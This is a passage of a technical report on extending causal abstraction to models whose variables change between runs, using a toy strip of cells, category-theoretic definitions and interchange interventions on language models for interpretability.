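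The τ-abstraction fails too. Holding the master switch off leaves every combination of lamps possible, so ω maps this intervention to the empty intervention, even though it can turn off a lamp that was on. Beckers and Halpern restore agreement by allowing only interventions that hold the master switch off, so that each lamp depends only on its own switch. We could also cover the states where the master switch is on. Both lamps are then on regardless of the other switches, so a single variable for "both lamps", with the master switch as its group, is enough.

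A state-dependent alignment does this in general. For each low-level state s, it specifies:

- a set V(s) of high-level variables that exist in s;
- for each variable X in V(s), a non-empty group Gₛ(X) of low-level variables, where groups in the same state do not overlap;
- a rule for reading the value of X off its group.

The abstraction map τ sends s to the variables in V(s) and their values. The strip 110110 has two variables, A and B. A's group is cells 1 and 2, and B's group is cells 4 and 5. The value of each variable is the number of cells in its group. The strip 111110 has one variable, whose group is cells 1 to 5.

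N, the number of objects, is now the size of V(s) and needs no group. This removes the problem that N and L₁ each needed all six cells. The groups no longer overlap, but the rule that assigns them still depends on cells outside a group, because we can tell that A ends at cell 2 only by checking that cell 3 is empty.

### Seven conditions

The intervention map may also depend on the state, so we write ωₛ(i) for the high-level operation that matches low-level act i in state s. An operation is something the program has a rule for, such as "lengthen A by 1". Low(s, i) is the low-level run that starts from s with act i, and High(h, j) is the program's run from high-level state h with operation j. We could then require the following.

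(a) Agreement in every run. For every state s and every allowed act i,

τ(Low(s, i)) = High(τ(s), ωₛ(i)),

except that the two sides may use different names for new variables. This is Beckers and Halpern's equation with a state-dependent ω. If the models are random, we first fix the outcomes of the random choices.

(b) Variables must be created and removed according to the program's rules. The map ωₛ selects an operation, and the program's rule for that operation determines which variables appear and disappear. The resulting variables must match the list of variables in the new low-level state. This condition adapts a method for comparing programs that allocate memory.

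(c) Independence from names requires that renaming the variables before an act gives the same result as applying the same renaming afterward. This condition comes from the theory of fresh names.

(d) Locality requires that if an act changes nothing in an object's group or immediately next to it, the object's variable still exists right after the act, with the same group and value. A constructive abstraction has this property automatically, because each high-level variable depends only on its own group. The new part is that changes immediately next to the group may also affect the variable.

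(e) Feasibility requires every operation that the program permits in its current state to match some low-level act in s. Beckers and Halpern require this of strong abstractions, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has a similar requirement for interventions on mechanisms.

**(f) Chaining.** If one map takes a low-level model to a middle model, and another takes the middle model to a high-level one, their composition satisfies the conditions. Geiger and colleagues state this for exact transformations, following Rubenstein and colleagues.

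(g) The definition reduces to the old one when every state has the same variables and groups. In that case, ωₛ is the same in every state and equals the ω that τ determines, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise recovers many published notions of abstraction as special cases of its own definitions.

### Testing the strip program

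The original strip program drew its objects at random and had no rule for changing them, so condition (b) requires some additions to it. Three operations cover every case of filling an empty cell, and which one applies depends only on how many of the cell's neighbours are full.

| Full neighbours | Operation | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Create an object of length 1 | 64 |
| One | Lengthen that neighbour's object by 1 | 96 |
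| Two | Merge the two objects and add 1 to their total length | 32 |

The counts cover all 192 ways to fill one empty cell of a six-cell strip. One step later, the program removes every object of length 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. With these rules, condition (a) holds in all 192 cases. If the merging rule did not count the filled cell, filling cell 3 of 110110 would give a length of 4 instead of 5, and (a) would fail in all 32 mergers.

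Comparing individual runs, as (a) does, catches errors that comparing only distributions would miss. The strips 110110, 110011 and 011011 are equally likely, and they are the only ones that contain two objects of length 2. Filling cell 3 merges the objects in the first strip, lengthens one in the second, and does nothing in the third, where the cell is already full. A program that ignored the strip and picked one of these three results at random would have the right probabilities on average, so it would pass a test that compared only distributions. But if the actual strip were 110110, it would give the wrong result two times in three.

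Condition (c) excludes the rule that a merged object keeps whichever name comes first in the alphabet. When A is on the left and B on the right, the left object's name survives, but if we swap the names, the right object's name survives. A rule that always keeps the left object's name satisfies (c), because it depends only on the objects' positions. Condition (d) excludes numbering objects from the left, because filling cell 1 of 000110 changes L₁, although that cell is neither in the original object nor next to it.

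If we follow objects by the cells they share, the program satisfies (a) to (d), but it can still fail (e). In 110100, object A occupies cells 1 and 2, and object B occupies cell 4. The program would permit us to lengthen A to 3. Suppose we may change only cells 1 to 3. There are eight ways to set them, and the resulting lengths are:

- one object of length 1, 2, 3 or 4, which always includes cell 4;
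- two objects with lengths 1 and 1 (in two ways), 1 and 2, or 2 and 1.

None of these is a separate first object of length 3 followed by B. If we may change the whole strip, three arrangements contain objects of lengths 3 and 1, in that order: 111010, 111001 and 011101. In all three, the second object lies to the right of cell 4, so it shares no cell with B. We would have removed B and created another object, which the program's operation does not do.

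We could permit an operation only when the strip has room for it. Checking the strip itself would make (e) hold trivially, so the program needs its own record of the room available. One yes-or-no variable per object is not enough. The first object has room to grow in both 100100 and 100010, but after it grows by one cell, it has room only in the second strip. The variable can therefore take two different values after the same operation, which violates (a).

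We can solve this by recording the length of every gap, including the gaps at the two ends. The program then satisfies all the conditions, but it no longer omits anything, because the lengths of the objects and gaps together determine the whole strip. Requiring both exact agreement in every run and complete feasibility therefore brings the summary of the strip back towards the detail it was supposed to omit.

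### Chaining maps and recovering the old definition

Most of condition (f) follows from the definition. To find the low-level group for a variable in the top model, we take its group in the middle model and combine the low-level groups of those variables. The combined groups are non-empty and do not overlap. Condition (a) also carries over if the first map matches each act with an operation that the second map covers. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes, an abstraction of a model carries over to an invertible re-description of it, which loses no detail.

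Chained maps do not preserve locality so easily. Suppose the middle model is the program with gaps, and the top model groups objects into clusters, with objects in the same cluster if gaps of exactly one cell separate them. The state 110000 has one cluster, which contains one object. Filling cell 4 gives 110100, where the cluster contains two objects. Cell 4 is neither in the original object nor next to it, so the chained map violates (d), although each of the two maps satisfies (d) in its own terms. The condition holds if we allow two cells on each side of the object. A general definition would have to let this allowance grow with each map in the chain.

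In the room with the weaker heater B, the high-level model wrongly predicts "warm" when only B is on. If we could choose ω freely, we could match turning on only B with "set K to 1 and W to cold", and the model would pass. Condition (g) forbids this because the room has the same variables in every state and τ determines that turning on only B matches "set K to 1".

We have to supply the three operations ourselves and impose (g) separately. It would be neater to derive (g) from one rule that determined ωₛ in every case, but the old rule can't do this, even if we apply it separately to each set of states with the same variables and groups. The old rule compares the low-level states that agree with an act and the high-level states that agree with its match. In the strip, the objects' groups are exactly the full cells, so each set contains a single strip. For example, the only strip with the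 groups of 110110 is 110110 itself. Its cell 3 is empty, so no state in the set agrees with "fill cell 3", and the rule gives no match.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, a framework for proving facts about programs, relates a detailed program to a simpler one in which each abstract state stands for a set of concrete states. Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Probabilistic Program Abstractions*, give the example of a whole number x from −2 to 2. If the abstract program records only whether x is negative, the abstract state "negative" stands for −2 and −1.

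An abstract program is sound if the real result is always among the results it allows. Suppose a program sets x to 0 if x is negative and otherwise adds 1. An abstract version records only whether x is below −4 and whether x is below 3. These facts often don't determine which branch the program takes, so the abstract version allows both. It can still prove that x never ends up below −4. In fact x never ends up negative, but the abstract version cannot prove this because neither recorded fact separates negative numbers from the rest.

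We could weaken (a) to soundness, which requires only that the real result be one of those the high-level program allows. For a strip with two objects of length 2, the program could respond to "fill cell 3" by allowing one object of length 5, two objects of lengths 3 and 2, or no change. This list includes the real result for all three strips, and the program does not have to record any gaps. Soundness avoids the pressure to add detail, but a program that always allowed every possible result would also be sound. We would therefore also have to require the list of results to be as short as the recorded information permits.

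Holtzen and colleagues replace the undetermined choices with coin flips, which makes the abstract program probabilistic. In one example, the concrete program draws a number a between 0 and 10. It then draws b from the same range if a is below 5, and from 0 to 20 otherwise, and draws c by the same rule, using b in place of a. The abstract program records only whether each number is below 5. It gives the probability that c is below 5 as 11/32, which is exact because each later draw depends only on whether the previous number is below 5.

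Their definition of soundness for probabilistic programs generally requires only that the program give the real result a probability above zero. For the strip, a program that gave a merger a probability of 98% and the other two results 1% each would be sound, although all three should have a probability of 1/3. To test the probabilities themselves, we need to require that they be equal in the two models, as Rubenstein and colleagues' definition does. Belle considers both standards, one in which the two models' probabilities agree exactly and a looser one in which the models agree only about which events are probable.

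Some combinations of recorded facts are impossible. For example, x cannot be below −4 without also being below 3. Holtzen and colleagues avoid such combinations by first setting whether x is below 3, then letting x be below −4 only if it is. A strip program could use the same method by creating objects one at a time and limiting each length to the remaining space.

The treatment of variables and interventions does not carry over. These abstract programs have a fixed number of yes-or-no variables, and the framework compares programs running without interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable matches a single low-level one. The framework can therefore help us replace (a), but it has nothing that corresponds to (b).

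### Matchings that grow during a run

Program semantics, the mathematical study of what programs mean, also has a standard method for comparing programs that create memory cells as they run. Suppose two programs keep student records. One stores them at addresses 100, 101 and so on. The other also writes a private log entry before each record, so its records are at addresses 8, 10 and so on. We want to show that the programs behave alike even though their memories always differ.

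We start with an empty matching between the two memories. Whenever both programs create a record for a student, we add the pair of addresses, first 100 with 8 and then 101 with 10. The log entries stay unmatched. We show that if matched records have the same contents before a step, they have the same contents after it, whatever pairs we have added so far. The proof also covers changes that a surrounding program makes to matched records, which resemble corresponding interventions.

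This is the closest model for (b) and (c). Each new pair of records enters the matching when the programs create them, so we don't need a list of all possible records in advance. The matching would work equally well if the records had different addresses.

In the standard form, the matching only grows and each record has at most one partner, so earlier conclusions stay valid later in the run. Objects in the strip, however, also merge and vanish, and after a merger neither of the old objects has its old group. We could give each pair an end as well as a beginning, and record which pairs a new one replaces, but then a fact about an object would hold only during that object's lifetime. The method also assumes that nobody interferes with the private log entries, whereas in the strip somebody can fill the empty cells between objects, which belong to no group.

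### Maps that cover part of a model

A map that covers only some of the high-level variables is useful when different states have different variables. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines such maps for models with fixed variables. In its example, the high-level model describes hunters, predators, deer and squirrels in a forest. One research team has a detailed model of hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another has a model of wolves, eagles, two species of deer, and squirrels. Neither team's model covers the whole forest, so the high-level model can't be an abstraction of either one in the usual sense.

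Each detailed model maps onto the part of the high-level model that it covers, and the test compares only interventions and outcomes within that part. The causal connections must also match, so one covered variable can affect another, possibly through uncovered variables, if and only if the corresponding detailed variables have such a connection.

Conditions (a) and (b) have to cover acts that lead from one arrangement of objects in the strip to another. If we treated each arrangement as a separate model with only the variables that exist in it, we could check the program for 110110 and for 111110 and never test whether filling cell 3 leads from the first to the second. Schooltink and Zennaro show that several maps can each be consistent without determining a unique high-level model. They conjecture that it would be enough for at least one map to constrain every causal connection.

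### The objection that a flexible map fits anything

The seven conditions allow a state-dependent ω to produce the agreement that the program should produce. For example, the strip program that records all the gaps satisfies all seven. Its operations can be replaced with a single one that swaps the current objects and gaps for any others that fit in the strip, keeping the names of those that stay the same. If ω matches every act with the swap that gives the right result, all seven conditions still hold, but ω now determines how objects are created, lengthened and merged. The program has no rules left for these changes, and the test checks only its rule for which objects vanish a step later.

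Research on neural networks has run into the same problem with maps that do not even vary from state to state. Sutter and colleagues' theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by which any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
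- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Because every input leaves a distinct trace in every layer, a sufficiently complex map can in effect look up the input and supply whatever state leads to the required output, performing the algorithm's computation itself. The researchers also found near-perfect maps for small language models that had never learned the task. In a larger model, a complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy even before the model began to learn the task, after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, which suggests that simple maps are more informative.

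Simplicity is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that records whether to carry a one when the model adds two-digit numbers. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They did not find such a variable using rotations alone, but they found one with high accuracy when they followed the rotations with a linear map on only two dimensions.

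The team then removed those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to barely use them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The team's explanation is that one direction in the layer distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and an unrelated direction shifts the answer by ten. The map connected the two, so swapping the first changed the second. They prove that under certain conditions linear maps can always create such connections, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

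*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three proposed restrictions that reduce the problem without eliminating it: groups that do not overlap, tests that penalise maps for assuming away a causal influence, and interventions on several variables at once. The first is weaker than usual for a state-dependent alignment, because the groups can be different in the next state. The third remains useful. For example, we can fill cells 3 and 4 of 110011 in either order. In both cases, one object grows to length 3 and then merges with the other, and the final length is 6. A program with a faulty merging rule would usually fail such tests, as long as ω has to use that rule.

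The removal test from *Parasite Features* also suggests checking that each high-level variable corresponds to something the low-level system uses. The strip passes this check because a cell's survival depends on its neighbours, so whether an object has a length of at least 2 affects what happens next.

Another restriction is to fix the map on some states and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues prove only that a perfect map exists. They note that it may be an extreme case of overfitting, and that it might not be possible to learn the map from limited data or use it on new inputs. They also recall an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on a standard.

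For the strip, a test on new states separates the two kinds of map. A table that lists the right result for every way of filling one cell has 192 entries for six cells and 10,485,760 for twenty, and the entries for six cells don't determine those for twenty. The three operations based on full neighbours work for a strip of any length. We could therefore add two requirements to the seven conditions. One short rule, stated in advance, would have to determine the groups and ωₛ in every state, and it would have to pass on larger systems than those we used to find it.

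These requirements are easy to apply here because an object in the strip is an unbroken row of full cells. For most objects people care about, such as a chair or a friend, nobody has a short rule that picks out the right particles in every state. We would have to learn the map from examples, and the main evidence for it would be its success on new cases.

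## Category-theoretic abstraction when the variables differ between runs

Category theory describes models and the maps between them in the same terms, so it lets us define abstraction more systematically than by collecting conditions one at a time. The published definitions still start from a fixed list of variables, but they show where they use that list and what we could change.

### Objects, processes, functors and natural transformations

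A category consists of objects and processes that lead from one object to another. If one process ends where another begins, we can join them into a single process. Each object also has a process that does nothing. For causal models, the objects can be finite sets of values, and a process takes a value from one set and returns a value from another, possibly at random. In the heated room, the mechanism for the temperature is a process from the four settings of the heaters to the temperatures 15, 17 and 19.

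Causal diagrams form a category too. Its objects are the names of variables, and its processes are drawings with one box for each mechanism. A functor maps one category to another and preserves how processes are joined. A causal model is a functor from drawings to actual processes. The drawing "K → W" records only that W depends on K. The model adds the possible values of K and W and the rule that connects them.

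A natural transformation connects two functors with one map for each object. For every process, applying the map before the process must give the same result as applying it after. In the heated room, the maps are the rules for reading K off the heaters and W off the temperature. We can run the low-level mechanism and then read off W, or read off K and then compute W with the high-level mechanism. If heater B is weaker, the two methods give different values of W when only B is on, so the reading rules are not a natural transformation.

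### Abstractions between queries

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, published in February 2026, Lorenz and Tull define abstraction in terms of queries. A query is a question about a model, such as what happens to W when we set K, and the model answers it with a process. An abstraction pairs each high-level query Q_H with at least one low-level query Q_L so that

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ,

where ∘ means "after". Answering the low-level query and then summarising the answer must give the same result as summarising the input and then answering the high-level query. The maps τ then form a natural transformation between the two models' answers.

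A downward abstraction chooses a low-level query for each high-level one, such as "set A and B" for "set K". Neither query specifies a value, so the equation must hold for all four settings of the heaters. An upward abstraction maps specific low-level interventions to high-level ones, such as "turn A on and B off" to "set K to 1". Several low-level interventions can map to the same high-level one, and some can map to none.

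Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions, which rely on a fixed alignment, are downward abstractions between queries about interventions. Slightly modified exact transformations are upward abstractions. Filling in the values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Lorenz and Tull consider downward abstractions more fundamental, and suggest that upward ones are prominent partly because researchers have focused on specific interventions.

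Their exact transformations do not require ω to preserve the order on interventions. They suggest it might be more natural to require ω to respect sequences, so that the match for one intervention followed by another is the first one's match followed by the second's. This implies the usual requirement that ω preserve order.

A mechanism-level abstraction also matches each high-level mechanism with a drawing of low-level mechanisms. In an example Lorenz and Tull take from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign that may run either of two advertisements. The high-level model counts the "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33 and records whether the petition passes. The mechanism for each group's count corresponds to the mechanisms of its 33 voters, drawn side by side.

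Some constructive abstractions have no such match. Suppose the heated room also has a light that comes on when somebody enters, and we put the light in the group for K. The high-level model also has a variable P for whether somebody is there. K's value doesn't depend on the light, so the equation still holds for every high-level intervention. But the light's mechanism needs an input from P, which the mechanism for K doesn't have, so no low-level drawing has the right inputs. This example adapts one of Lorenz and Tull's.

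Lorenz and Tull give an exact condition for when a match exists. For each high-level variable X, we trace causes backwards from the group for X, stopping at the groups for X's direct causes. If the mechanisms are deterministic, the trace must never reach the group for any other variable. If they are random, the traces for two different variables must not meet. Otherwise, two high-level mechanisms would each contain a copy of the same random mechanism, and the copies could give different results. When the condition holds, we can define the abstraction through mechanisms alone, without mentioning interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions satisfy it.

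In October 2025, Englberger and Dhami defined abstraction as a natural transformation between mechanisms. They get the high-level graph from the low-level one by merging variables, or by deleting a variable and connecting its causes directly to its effect. They don't allow deleting a variable that directly affects two others. Lorenz and Tull say that this definition needs a correction, and that the corrected version describes mechanism-level abstraction.

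Englberger and Dhami also consider maps in the opposite direction, which start from a high-level value and fill in the low-level detail at random. These maps suit summaries that group low-level values by their causes rather than their effects. Suppose an advertisement raises one voter's chance of voting "yes" from 1/2 to 2/3 and another's from 1/3 to 1/2. If exactly one of them votes "yes", it is the first voter with probability 2/3, whether or not the advertisement ran. The total therefore contains as much information about the advertisement as the individual votes do.

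The strip's list of lengths fails this reversed test. The list can be (2) after one step whether it was (2) or (2, 1, 1) before. If it was (2), the surviving object could be in any of five places. If it was (2, 1, 1), the strip must have been 110101, so the surviving object is in cells 1 and 2. No single rule for filling in the cells works in both cases.

### How errors add up

Exact abstractions of either kind can be chained, but Lorenz and Tull leave approximate ones to future work. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) had already shown that the errors of approximate abstractions can cause problems when we simplify a model in stages.

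In the paper's example, two air conditioners have settings from 1 to 100 and affect a temperature that also ranges from 1 to 100. We simplify the model in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then the other. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both air conditioners set to 100, the first step has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the error of the final model relative to the original is 1.52. The original gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give a probability of about 0.01.) In other examples, each step's error can be as small as we like while the overall error is as large as we like.

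Rischel and Weichwald therefore use a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose we flip a fair coin to decide which of two models produces a result. The distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the result gives about the coin, so it is 0 if the models agree and 1 if their results never overlap. To test an abstraction, they choose a high-level intervention, carry it out in the low-level model in a way drawn from a specified distribution, summarise the result, and measure its distance from the high-level prediction. The abstraction's error is the largest such distance for any high-level intervention. They prove that the error of two abstractions in sequence is at most the sum of their separate errors. For the air conditioners, the separate errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the error of the two in sequence is 0.37.

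This measure also helps with created variables because it compares only probabilities, so we do not have to decide how far a run with one object of length 5 is from a run with two objects of length 2. Suppose the strip is 110110, we fill cell 3, and a program that knows only the two lengths gives equal probabilities to (5), (3, 2) and (2, 2). The true result is (5), so the distance is about 0.68. The disadvantage is that every definite mistake has a distance of 1, whether the program predicts a length of 4 instead of 5 or an empty strip.

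Rischel and Weichwald prove their result for models with finitely many fixed variables. But the main step of the proof uses only processes between finite sets, so that step also applies when the members of a set are whole runs with different variables.

### Where the list of variables is fixed

Lorenz and Tull begin with a signature, a list of variables and mechanisms. Every diagram uses only what is on this list, and the model assigns a meaning to each item. An intervention can replace mechanisms but must keep the same variables. If the diagram has one line, or wire, for each length in the strip, no intervention can add a wire for a new object. Englberger and Dhami also begin with a fixed graph, as do Rischel and Weichwald.

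The equation τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ doesn't require a separate wire for each variable. Lorenz and Tull describe exact transformations using only two objects, "in" and "out". We could allow created variables by letting "out" be the set of all possible runs, whatever variables each contains, but then the definition wouldn't specify where to find a particular object in the strip.

Englberger and Dhami relax a related assumption, that several variables can jointly take every combination of their separate values. In their example, a two-dimensional layer of a neural network represents three concepts, each with its own direction. They use a weaker kind of functor, called lax, which only needs a map from combinations of separate values to joint values. This does not solve the strip's problem with N and L₁, because the map would have to send the impossible combination N = 0 and L₁ = 3 to some real state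 of the strip, and any choice would be arbitrary. A map in the other direction, from real states to combinations, would fit better.

### A family of models joined by maps

We could give the strip four high-level models, one for each possible number of objects, and join them with maps from old objects to the new objects they become. When two objects merge, the map sends both to the same new object. But emptying a cell can split an object, and a function can't send one object to two, so the maps would have to be relations.

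A category suits this arrangement because we can join two processes only if one ends where the other begins. An intervention on an object can therefore come only after the object's creation.

We can then adapt Lorenz and Tull's requirement about sequences. The match for "fill cell 3, then cell 4" would have to be the match for filling cell 3 in the original state, followed by the match for filling cell 4 in the new state. A state-dependent ω would then have to preserve sequences instead of the old order on interventions. However, a program with a single operation that swaps the old objects for the right new ones still meets this requirement, because two such swaps in a row also produce the right objects.

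The number of objects is also too coarse an index. If a strip has two objects, filling cell 3 can leave it with one (from 110110), two (from 110011) or three (from 100010). To treat this act as a set of maps between models, we have to divide the states further by which of the cell's neighbours are full.

Schooltink and Zennaro have developed part of this option for causal abstraction, but their maps lead from several detailed models to one coarser model, and the strip needs the reverse. Each of their maps covers some of the coarser model's variables, while each map from the strip would cover some of the strip's states. Their maps need not preserve cause and effect, and a separate error measures how far they fail to do so. We could measure the strip's maps this way, but the error would have to include acts that lead from one model to another. Lorenz and Tull also cite related work by D'Acunto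 and colleagues on networks of causal abstractions.

### A list on a single wire

Another option is to keep the drawing fixed and let one wire carry a list of any length. For the strip, this gives the earlier model with one list of lengths before the step and another after it. Write λ for the map from cells to lists, S for one step of the strip, and D for the rule that deletes every 1 from a list. Then

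λ ∘ S = D ∘ λ

for all 64 strips. For example, 110100 becomes 110000 after one step, which gives the list (2). If we make the list first, we get (2, 1), and deleting the 1 also gives (2). M is the number of items left, so both routes always give the same M.

The model also satisfies the mechanism-level definition, because D corresponds to a drawing of the six cells' mechanisms. The equation holds for strips of any length. A single model for all lengths has an infinite set of lists, so it needs a category that allows infinite sets, such as the one Englberger and Dhami use.

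An ordinary intervention has to replace the whole list, because no wire stands for a particular object. To change one object, we need an edit that reads the old list and returns a new one. Lorenz and Tull allow this, because their interventions can replace a mechanism with any other that creates no causal cycle. We can add a mechanism that normally passes the list unchanged to the step, and let the intervention replace that mechanism with the edit.

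Only some edits to the strip then have an exact match. The table shows whether the old list determines the new one.

| Change to the strip | Effect on the list | Determined by the old list? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first object | Drop the first item | Yes |
| Empty the first cell of the first object | Subtract 1 from the first item, and drop it if it reaches 0 | Yes |
| Extend the first object one cell to the right | (2, 2) becomes (5) or (3, 2) | No |
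| Fill cell 3 | (2, 2) becomes (5), (3, 2) or stays the same | No |

Removing or shortening the first object never depends on the gaps, but extending it does. Unlike ordinary interventions on cells, these edits change different cells depending on where the first object is. For example, to remove the first object, we empty every cell until we have passed a 1 followed by a 0.

With a list, the drawing also doesn't show which objects affect which. It has one wire before the step and one after it, and would look the same if each object's survival depended on all the others. We can recover this information by building D from a rule for a single item, "keep it if it is at least 2", and applying the rule to each item separately. The drawing would then need a special box that applies a smaller drawing to each item of a list.

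The list option therefore needs no new definition of abstraction if we only intervene on whole lists or use edits. We constructed the application to the strip for this report. To locate single objects inside the list and follow them from one list to the next, we would have to add a rule to the published definitions.

### Fresh names as random draws

A list also numbers its objects, so removing the first one changes the numbers of all the others. We could instead give each object a fresh name. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (Sabok, Staton and colleagues, 2020) shows how to treat fresh names as random numbers. To create a name, the program draws a number from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. Two draws are equal with probability zero, so the program can avoid repeating names without recording which ones are in use.

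Sabok and colleagues test this idea on a small programming language that creates and compares names. Suppose a program creates a name, keeps it secret, and returns a test of whether any given name is the secret one. The test will never succeed because the name isn't available outside the program, so the program should be equivalent to one whose test always fails. Standard models of fresh names without randomness treat these two programs as different, but the random model treats them as the same. For programs that return simple functions of names and yes-or-no values, they prove that two programs have the same meaning in the random model exactly when they behave the same way inside every larger program.

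For the strip, a wire could carry a set of names, each with a length. Someone outside the program could intervene on an object only if the program had revealed its name. Fresh names would improve the list option, but the drawing would remain fixed, so a signature would still be needed. Fresh names also wouldn't determine which objects in different runs are counterparts, for instance after a merger.

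This is only a possibility for causal abstraction, because the theorem of Sabok and colleagues is about what surrounding programs can detect, but an intervention can reach inside a program. Suppose one program flips a coin, copies the result and returns the copy, and another flips two coins and returns the second. Surrounding programs can't distinguish them, since both return heads half the time. But if we hold the first coin at heads, the first program always returns heads, while the second still returns heads half the time. An abstraction would therefore have to compare the programs' drawings, including the internal wires, as well as their overall meanings.

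*Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses a more recent semantics that combines fresh names with a family of spaces. Each type of value has one space for each set of names in use. The space of numbers is the same for every set of names, while the space of names is the set itself. Whenever one set of names contains another, a map goes from the smaller set's space to the larger set's. This family suits programs that only add variables. Because its maps come only from inclusions, it has none for an object that vanishes or for two that merge, and the strip needs both kinds of map.

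## Interchange interventions between inputs of different length and structure

Testing any of these extensions means comparing runs that have different variables. Researchers usually test large systems with interchange interventions, which copy a variable's value from a source run into a base run. When a program creates variables as it runs, the variable may be missing from one or both runs.

### The four cases in the strip

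Suppose we copy L₂, the length of the second object, from a source strip into a base strip. We then check whether the strip program correctly predicts M, the number of objects that survive the next step.

| Which strips contain L₂ | Base | Source | What copying L₂ could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 101100 | 110010 | Shorten the base's second object to 1 |
| Only the base | 110110 | 111000 | Remove the second object, leave it alone, or exclude the pair |
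| Only the source | 110000 | 110110 | Add an object of length 2, leave the base alone, or exclude the pair |
| Neither | 110000 | 011100 | Leave the base alone, or exclude the pair |

Even when both strips contain L₂, we can't transfer its value by copying cells. The second object occupies cells 3 and 4 of the base, 101100, but cell 5 of the source, 110010. Copying cells 3 and 4 into the base gives 100000, which has no second object. Copying cell 5 gives 101110, where the second object has length 3. Instead, we have to rebuild the base's second object with length 1, starting at the same cell as before, which gives 101000. Sometimes the new value doesn't fit. If the base is 110100 and the source is 101111, the result should have objects of length 2 and 4, which need seven cells, but the strip has only six. We then have to exclude the pair or let something else in the base change.

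When the base contains L₂ but the source does not, the possible rules make different predictions. Removing the second object from 110110 lowers M from 2 to 1, while leaving it alone keeps M at 2. Removal also changes N, the number of objects, so it is not an intervention on L₂ alone.

When only the source contains L₂, adding an object requires choosing where to put it. An object of length 2 could turn 110000 into 110110 or 110011. M is 2 in both cases, but filling cell 3 would then affect the two strips differently. In 001100 there is no room for a separate second object of length 2.

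When neither strip contains L₂, there is nothing to copy, so the two models agree whenever they would have agreed without an intervention. Counting these pairs as successes therefore inflates the accuracy.

These cases are common. Among randomly drawn pairs of strips, both strips contain L₂ in 43% of pairs, only the base in 23%, only the source in 23%, and neither in 12%. Both strips contain L₃ in only 1.2% of pairs, and neither does in 79%.

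In a neural network, each rule becomes a prediction that could be wrong, because we copy activity from a chosen place and observe its effect instead of choosing the low-level change ourselves, as we do in the strip.

### Matching parts of a text by their role

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the model updates. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy all or part of a vector from a token in the source text to a token in the base text. If the texts differ in length, the tenth token might be a name in one and a verb in the other, so researchers need a rule for matching tokens.

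*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a circuit, a small set of a model's connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. The method divides each text into spans with labels such as "subject". The subject might be "war" in one text and "Black Plague" in another, and the method treats both as a single position. It estimates the effect of replacing each connection's signal with the signal from another text, adds up the effects within each span, and averages over texts.

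They applied this to three tasks. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B identified which of two people receives something. Llama-3-8B also identified which profession a pronoun refers to, in sentences where a gender stereotype had misled it. They used 500 texts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, measuring how often the circuit alone predicted the same next token as the whole model. Circuits that distinguished positions needed fewer connections to reach high agreement, and orders of magnitude fewer in the task with years.

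The choice of spans affected how faithful small circuits were. When a language model proposed spans for the year task without being told which tokens mattered most, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. People had separated the first two digits from the last two, and small circuits based on their spans were more faithful than those based on the model's.

This method lets a span vary in length, but every text must have the same spans in the same order. A text about three people would need different spans from a text about two, so Haklay and colleagues could not evaluate them together. One of their tests nevertheless resembles a pair in which only the base contains the variable. The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the replacement text has three different names, so a high-level variable that records which name appears twice would have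 no value there. The test measures only how much each connection contributes to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", so it can be run without predicting what should happen when there is no value to copy.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that an alignment can't stay at a fixed token position even in simple tasks. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the token for the correct answer moves when the question gets longer. The benchmark therefore allows the token position in an alignment to differ for each text. Its baselines use a few tokens chosen by role, such as the last token or the letter of the correct option.

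The high-level model for these questions has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter. Suppose the correct option in the source is third and has the letter Q, while the third option in the base has the letter C. Copying the position should make the model answer C, and copying the letter should make it answer Q. The table gives the accuracy of a method that learns a rotation of the vectors, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

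| Questions | Model | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | Gemma-2 2B | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) |
| Colours of objects | Llama-3.1 8B | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) |
| Colours of objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78% (100%) | 86% (95%) |
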